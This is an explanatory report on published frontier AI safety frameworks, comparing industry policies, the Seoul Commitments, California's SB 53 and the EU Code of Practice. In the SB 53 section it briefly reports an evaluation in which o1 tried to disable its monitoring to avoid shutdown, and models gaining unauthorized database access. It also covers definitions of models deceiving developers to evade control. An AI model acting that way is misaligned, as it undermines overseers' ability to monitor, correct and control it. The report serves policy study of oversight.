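# Published frontier safety frameworks in California, the European Union and Chinese industry

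## What is a frontier safety framework, and where did the template come from?

A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that people can no longer reliably control. Ordinary harms such as bias or fraud mostly fall under other company policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 at least twelve companies had one. California now requires large developers to write and publish one. The European Union accepts a framework as part of one way to show compliance with its AI Act, and Chinese companies and institutes have issued their own safety commitments and risk-management frameworks.

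These documents look much alike. To judge whether they also lead developers in the three places to make the same decisions, the reader needs to know something about how a framework works and where its standard parts came from.

### The if-then rule

At the core of most frameworks is a conditional promise. If a model has capability X, the developer will not release it until safeguard Y is in place. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on such promises, gives an example about weapons. Few people know how to produce and release a chemical or biological weapon that could kill on a large scale, but their number could increase greatly if a model could advise novices as a human expert would. The developer therefore commits in advance to release such a model only in a form from which even a determined user cannot extract that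 advice, and to store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A company that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

People who disagree about when, or whether, such a model will arrive can accept the same rule. Those who expect one soon will also expect real safeguards soon, and those who expect none are agreeing to little more than some testing.

The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces an example from Anthropic's policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and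 deploy them.

An evaluation is a test of how close a model comes to a threshold. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and some equipment, tell them to build a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes a substitute. Novices simulate the core steps of an attack with and without the model, and testers measure how much access raises their success rate. Quicker tests put biology and chemistry questions to the model. A model that fails easy questions is unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, but passing them does not show that it is one. Testers can also miss an ability that better prompting, extra training or more tools would bring out. Careful developers therefore work hard to draw out a model's best performance,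 and they act when it nears the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed.

In practice, it has been hard to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but the results don't establish that the risk is high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had turned on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 despite the uncertainty. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recorded that OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions that year because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. Someone in the company therefore has to decide under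 uncertainty whether to add safeguards, and two companies with the same sentence in their frameworks can decide differently.

The "then" half names the safeguards that keep a dangerous ability from doing harm. To limit misuse, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers, and pay testers to try to get past these defenses. They also protect the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and train it to stop refusing, so a theft can undo most of the safeguards against misuse. This scheme is an awkward fit for developers that publish their weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese ones do.

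Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are working. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI committed to scoring its models both before and after mitigation. A model might rate "high" for CBRN risk without safeguards and "medium" with them. Release depended on the rating with safeguards, while security requirements depended on the rating without them, because a thief would get the weights without the filters. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2026), frameworks now commonly require some analysis of residual risk, or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe).

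Thorough evaluation is expensive, and lawmakers want a cheap way to pick out the models that need it. Their usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For a language model, a common estimate is six operations for every parameter (weight) and every token (fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about

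6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is just below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk". The United States' AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* treats it as a proxy until direct measures of capability mature, useful as one of several triggers for closer evaluation. Developers can also disagree about which computations to count.

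### From one company's policy to a common text

The idea took shape at METR, which was still called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists what a good policy should specify: which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe, which protections the developer needs, how it will catch warning signs early, whether it is prepared to pause, and how others can verify that it keeps its commitments. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It hoped that companies would solve the practical problems first, so that later rules could use their solutions. It also accepted that a developer convinced that reckless rivals posed an unacceptable danger might in some scenarios continue past its own limits, provided it told its employees, its board and the state that its scaling was no longer safe.

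Anthropic had adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy a week before METR's post, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Anthropic (2023) confined the policy to catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation (such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the US biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put its own models of the time at level 2, which meant they showed early signs of dangerous ability, but nothing reliable enough to be useful or beyond what a search engine could supply. Level 3 covered models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. Anthropic promised unusually strong security for these models and said it would not deploy them if expert testers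 found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It left level 4 for later. The scheme implied a temporary pause in training more powerful models if capabilities advanced faster than safeguards.

In October 2023 the UK's technology department issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling". Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues measured Anthropic's policy against this guidance in *Responsible Scaling*. OpenAI published its own framework on December 18. It tracked four categories of risk (cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy) and graded each from low to critical. After mitigation, a model had to score "medium" or below to be deployed, and "high" or below to be developed further. OpenAI conceded that its estimates of where these levels lay were speculative.

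Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a framework based on "critical capability levels". It left the choice of safeguards for each level to case-by-case judgment, whereas the two earlier frameworks specified them, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out. So before any law required these frameworks, they shared a form but differed in how firmly they committed companies to particular safeguards.

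### The Seoul Commitments

On May 21, 2024, the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which turned a practice of three companies into an international template. The sixteen signatories announced that day included the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese company, Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

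The signatories agreed to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment. They would set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they had chosen them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They would describe the safeguards that keep risk within those thresholds and the steps they would follow if a model reached one. They would continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that the residual risk stayed below the thresholds, and "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy it at all. The other commitments cover internal responsibilities and resources, and public transparency (with exceptions for commercially sensitive information). The signatories would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

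That promise is strong on paper, but its strength depends almost entirely on the thresholds, which each company writes for itself as a number or a sentence. The text calls for "input from trusted actors" on the thresholds, including home governments "as appropriate", but it gives nobody a veto and names no inspector or penalty.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows how they had responded by late 2025. Twelve had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies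 with frameworks more than doubled during 2025. The French summit's deadline probably explains much of that increase.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR compared the twelve documents in December 2025 and identified nine recurring elements.

| Element | What it covers | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
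| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a model in service | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the developer will withhold a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the developer will stop building it | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Effort to avoid underestimating the model in tests | 7 |
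| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When tests take place, and how often | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating | How and when the policy itself changes | 12 |

All twelve developers promise some safeguards for deployed models, some oversight and some revision of their frameworks. Fewer include the elements that could force them to give up a product. Four state no conditions for halting development, and five don't commit to testing a model's full capabilities. The tally records only whether an element is present, so a vague intention counts as much as a firm promise. METR warns that the frameworks differ substantially. For instance, Nvidia and Cohere emphasize domain-specific risks rather than only catastrophic ones.

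The frameworks also change. METR counted eight companies that state conditions for halting development, using version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0, from February 2026, on the grounds that a developer that stops alone merely falls behind. They add that the pause had always been conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. The company that began the practice might therefore no longer count among the eight.

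### Three routes out of the template

The template has since spread beyond individual companies in three forms. California made it law. Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union included it in the July 2025 Code of Practice. Signatories of the code's Safety and Security chapter write a Safety and Security Framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In China it became an industry pledge, the AI Safety Commitments, which the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) issued in December 2024 with 17 companies as first signatories. Anthropic and Williams and Freund both trace the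 Californian and European texts to the company frameworks. The origin of the Chinese pledge is less certain, though Zhipu had signed the Seoul text seven months earlier.

### A test for convergence

Two regimes may share document elements, decisions or conduct. Document elements include thresholds, evaluations and a named person in charge. Regimes share decisions when those elements require developers under either regime to make the same choice after the same test result, such as withholding a model that could guide a novice to a weapon. They share conduct when developers under both actually withhold such models, delay releases or fit comparable safeguards.

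Developers with similar published frameworks can make different release decisions. Suppose two developers each publish a page on biological thresholds. One sets the threshold at useful help to a novice, the other at the design of a new pathogen. If a model can coach a novice but cannot design anything new, only the second developer's framework allows its release, although a checklist would score the two documents the same. Two developers may also set the same threshold, and one may release a model that crosses it anyway.

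Headings are quick to compare, but comparing decisions requires establishing where each threshold lies, what happens when it is reached and who may grant an exception. Evidence of conduct is mostly outside the framework, in test reports, release dates and incidents, and companies can act alike for reasons unrelated to any framework, such as pressure from customers. Only shared decisions and shared conduct amount to substantive convergence, since frameworks can have the same elements on paper without either.

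## What must a developer publish under California's SB 53?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects and to follow it. The law made a voluntary practice mandatory, but it lets the developer decide almost everything in the framework, including where to set capability thresholds and what to do when a model reaches one.

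### Who has to write one

The law covers frontier models, meaning foundation models (trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the first run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

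Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write a framework. Smaller ones must publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents.

In October 2025, few models exceeded the compute threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, wrote that recent OpenAI and xAI models did and expected other major labs' models to follow soon. DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese company that crossed both thresholds would still be subject to the law. Senator Scott Wiener,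 who wrote the bill, told an Assembly hearing that doing business in California triggers it, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the revenue threshold. They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, and that the law should be based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them.

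### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The framework has to deal only with "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

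- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The act also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and risks from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under a later section of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), losses in the value of equity, such as those from a collapse in share prices, do not count toward the billion dollars.

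The second cause covers only what a model does without human oversight, so it excludes a cyberattack in which a human criminal directs the model, however much damage the attack does. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated July 16, describes an earlier, broader version of the bill that covered models able to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. That version also counted harm from a scheme or course of conduct, so many small thefts might together have reached the total. However, its casualty figure was higher, at 100 people rather than 50.

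### The ten items

A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten matters.

| Subject | What the developer must describe | What the law itself fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside standards | How it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices | Nothing; the developer picks the standards |
| Thresholds | How it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | No level of capability; several tiers are optional |
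| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards in response to those assessments | No particular safeguard or degree of protection |
| Deployment decisions | How it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house | No test of adequacy and no ban on deployment |
| Third parties | How it uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards | No minimum of outside testing |
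| Updates | How it revises the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report | A yearly review and a 30-day publication rule; the developer sets the triggers |
| Weight security | How it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized change or transfer, by insiders or outsiders | No security level |
| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | A definition and reporting deadlines; the response is up to the developer |
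| Governance | Which internal practices ensure that it carries all this out | No required officer, committee or board role |
| Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that circumvent oversight | Regular summaries to a state office; no limit on use |

None of the ten items sets a safety standard. The entries in the right-hand column are only deadlines, definitions or recipients. Before the bill's final passage, the committee's staff wrote in a second analysis, dated September 11, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only has developers explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks (the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025)). On that reading, a company that uses no outside testers can satisfy the item on third parties by saying so.

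In the earlier example, one developer sets its threshold at useful help to a novice and the other sets it at the design of a new pathogen. Both would satisfy SB 53, but only the first would have to apply its safeguards to a model that can coach a novice.

None of the ten items covers when a developer would withhold a model. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener presented the bill as writing the companies' voluntary commitments into law and linked to the Seoul text. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model altogether "in the extreme". A developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards before deployment, but SB 53 does not bar it from deploying the model, whatever the review finds, unless its own framework rules that out.

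The item on weight security covers only unreleased weights, so it matters little for a developer that publishes its weights. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with weights that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Theft of a frontier model's weights is therefore not reportable if it has not yet hurt anyone. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if lives are in imminent danger.

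The internal-use item covers models that the public may never see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study on which the legislature drew, gives one reason for it. The report cites OpenAI's account of a test that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran on the o1 model. The testers led the model to believe that they were monitoring it and would shut it down if it pursued its goal. In 5% of cases, it tried to disable the monitoring. A company that relies on such a model for its own research can face this problem long before release.

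### Keeping to the framework, and changing it

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Failing to comply with the framework is itself a violation, for which the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. This is the main legal difference from the Seoul Commitments. If a company promises in its framework to get an outside biological evaluation before every release and then skips one, it has broken the law even if the model is harmless. A competitor that never made that promise would not violate its framework by skipping the evaluation.

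The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need approval for the change, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. A company could therefore work under a new policy for up to 30 days while the public still sees the old one, and the statute does not specify which version binds it during that time. This rule permits changes such as Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause in February 2026, provided that the company publishes the new text and its reasons.

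Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies, but SB 53 has no such provision.

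The statute also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt, which would normally protect an honest mistake about a model's abilities but not an announcement of tests the company had not run.

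### The report on each model

The framework is a standing policy, and the transparency report shows how the developer applied it to one model. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. At a minimum, the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

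Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they conducted under the framework, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfill the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the document that many companies already issue with a new model.

The framework therefore determines which assessments the company performs, and so which results its report has to summarize. Depending on what they committed to, one company may have to summarize the results of controlled trials with novices and another only those of a short quiz of biology questions. The framework also determines when a modified model needs a new report.

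Large developers send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

### How the bill came to ask for so little

Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, was much more demanding. It would have required developers to have safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely, and it would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to hire independent auditors, and a new state board would have issued guidance and updated the rules. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of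 Privacy Forum, a think tank. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he asked a group of academics and policy experts to provide that analysis.

Their study, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025. It took no position on any bill and proposed an approach it called "trust but verify". The report argued that developers know their models better than anyone else, so policy should draw on their expertise and require them to disclose what they know. But developers also have a commercial interest in what they disclose, so outsiders must be able to check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues supported the need for outside checks with two historical examples. Tobacco companies'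 own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid to spread public doubt, and oil companies stressed uncertainty even though their own climate models were accurate. The report concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for third-party assessment of AI risks, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

Major developers still had much to disclose. The group relied on a 2024 index that scored 14 of them on transparency. On average, they earned 47% of the available points for what they disclosed about risks and 31% for what they disclosed about mitigations.

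Until July 2025, SB 53 dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener then added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that he summed up the difference from SB 1047 on social media as "No liability". The bill would require companies to disclose their practices without making them liable for harm their models caused.

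The Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter on July 16. The draft in the committee's July analysis would have required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", including the actions they would take at each threshold. Their reports on new models would have had to state whether a model had reached a threshold, what the company had done about it, and why it had decided to deploy the model. The first time a model reached a threshold, the company would have had to notify the attorney general. From 2030, independent auditors would have checked every year whether developers followed their protocols and whether the protocols were clear enough to judge compliance. Staff compared a system without audits to letting students grade their own exams. The draft delayed the audits until 2030 because the auditing industry was still immature.

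Even this version let the companies decide what their safety protocols would contain, though they would then have to follow them. "They will be defining their own safety protocols," the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

Amendments dated September 5 removed most of the July additions, including the audits, the requirement for specific detail, the actions at each threshold, the reasons for deployment and the notice to the attorney general. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and moved reports on internal use out of public view. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the September hearing that the changes came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. The amendments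 strengthened the bill in one respect by adding an express duty to "comply with" the framework. The Assembly then passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29.

The loss of the threshold provisions probably matters more for convergence than the loss of the audits. The July draft would have required each developer to publish its thresholds and what it would do if a model reached them, then report whether each model had done so. Outsiders could have compared two companies' rules and seen whether similar results led to similar decisions. The enacted text requires a description of how the company approaches thresholds and mitigations, which can be much vaguer.

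### Should companies set their own thresholds?

The argument for letting developers set their own thresholds is that nobody can yet reliably measure how much a model would help a novice make a weapon. A legislature that wrote a threshold into law in 2025 might well have chosen the wrong one and been slow to correct it. But waiting for good evidence is also dangerous, because the harm may come first. Bommasani and colleagues called this the "evidence dilemma", a term they took from an international scientific report. They proposed policies that generate evidence, under which companies try different methods and publish the results, and lawmakers learn which methods should become rules.

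The Carnegie Endowment developed this argument in November 2026 in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. The report noted that previously hypothetical risks were documented in the year after the law passed: models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and had gained unauthorized access to outside databases. *Trust but Verify* still favored letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify the companies' claims. It said California had yet to decide several basic matters, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also urged the state to strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

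These endorsements are not independent of one another. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 California report, co-wrote Carnegie's commentary on the law and led the 2026 report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report and write the 2026 one, has since moved to Anthropic.

Anthropic made a different argument when it supported the bill. It wrote to the committee that, without a legal duty, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A duty to publish stops a rival from gaining an edge by disclosing nothing, but it does less to stop one from gaining an edge by setting a lax threshold.

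*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the law a good first step but argued that nothing in it prevents a company from announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing an updated policy. SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already in use.

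ARI is right that a framework with high thresholds, modest safeguards and a sentence or two on each of the ten subjects would meet every requirement in the text. Its extreme example is less likely and may go too far, because the statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a page without any such protocols would arguably not qualify. The duty to comply may even encourage weak frameworks, since a company risks a penalty for breaking a strict promise and can reduce that risk by making a loose one. Publicity creates pressure for stronger frameworks. Bommasani and colleagues hoped that disclosure would start a "race to the top", because customers and critics could see who lagged behind. But they expected this to work when outsiders verified the disclosures, and the legislature had removed the audits.

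The argument from evidence also supports less freedom than SB 53 grants. Lawmakers can learn from variety only if companies are free to choose different thresholds and must describe them precisely enough for others to compare the results. The July draft would have let developers choose their thresholds but required specific detail, whereas the enacted law also allows vague descriptions.

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 have developers write and publish their own frameworks, and Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring both states. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed was stricter. It banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

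## What does the EU Code of Practice require in a Safety and Security Framework?

A developer that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promises to state how much risk it will accept from a model, and to go ahead with the model only if the risk is within that limit. California's SB 53 has no such rule. The developer sets the limit itself but has to justify it to the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework.

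### The duties in the AI Act

The Code is voluntary, but it is based on the EU AI Act, a binding law that places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Roughly, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, for instance through harm to public health, security or fundamental rights.

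The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue against the classification at the same time, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

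Article 55 then gives the provider four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

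A provider must therefore reduce its systemic risks, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach and follow that description. Publishing a model's weights does not remove the EU requirement. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. A Chinese developer that offered an open-weight model in the EU would have the same four duties if the model's training exceeded the threshold.

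Article 55 does not explain how providers should meet its requirements. The Code, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, explains this in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows such a standard, regulators presume that it complies, which is called a "presumption of conformity".

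The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity. The Code's safety chapter also warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025, before the Omnibus, that signatories would have this presumption.

The Omnibus, the main amendment to the AI Act so far, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate part of the act, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not amend Articles 51 to 55 or their starting date of August 2, 2025. It removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through a formal implementing act and told the Commission to publish its assessment of whether they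 are adequate. It did not change what a signatory must put in its framework or when the Commission could begin enforcing these duties, which remained August 2, 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Who signed, and what the others must do

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on August 1, 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. That chapter matters only to the few providers with the most advanced models, so for many of the smaller signatories, signing probably has little effect on how they manage severe risks.

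Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Zhipu are not on the list either, although Zhipu had signed the Seoul Commitments.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures in a gap analysis. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face smaller fines.

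The gap analysis makes the Code a standard of comparison even for Meta, which did not sign it. A non-signatory can use different methods, but it will probably have to explain each important difference to officials. CSET argues that tests and safeguards for the EU may well reach users outside Europe too, because training a model of this size is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to build a separate one for each jurisdiction.

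A company that signs the Code can withdraw at any time. The AI Office said it would treat early signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. It must review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign the new version.

### Writing the Framework and keeping it current

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments. The first is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. This commitment's four measures cover creating, implementing, updating and giving notice of the Framework.

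Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must give a high-level description of everything the company does, or plans to do, to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It must also contain several specific items:

- the trigger points at which the company will run quick tests on a model, and the reasons for choosing them;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including a series of risk tiers, with reasons;
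- the safeguards that the company would need at each tier;
- an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for what;
- how the company will update the document.

The Code's requirement that a company estimate when it will have a model in its next risk tier is unusual. A company might write that it sees a 60% chance of having a model in its next biological risk tier within a year, and it would have to state its assumptions. The AI Office can then see in advance when stronger safeguards are likely to become necessary, and can later judge how good the company's foresight was.

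Measure 1.2 covers implementation. The company runs the quick tests throughout a model's life, at points it may define by time, training compute, stage of development or other criteria. It conducts a full assessment at least before it puts the model on the market, and again if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must normally also repeat the assessment every six months. It need not redo parts that are still appropriate.

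Measure 1.3 requires the company to assess the Framework every 12 months after it puts a model on the market. It must do so earlier if it has reasonable grounds to think that it is not following the Framework or that the Framework has become inadequate. A serious incident with a similar model elsewhere could provide such grounds. In the assessment, the company must record each departure from the Framework and the reasons for it, and plan a remedy if it could happen again. Every update to the Framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

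Under Measure 1.4, the company gives the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework and each update. The deadlines fit together as follows.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | Two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after the provider knows that it will |
| Confirm the Framework internally | Four weeks after that notification, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market |
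| Give the AI Office the Framework or an update | Five business days after confirmation |
| Assess the Framework | Every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if there are grounds |
| Give the AI Office the report on a model | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later under conditions |
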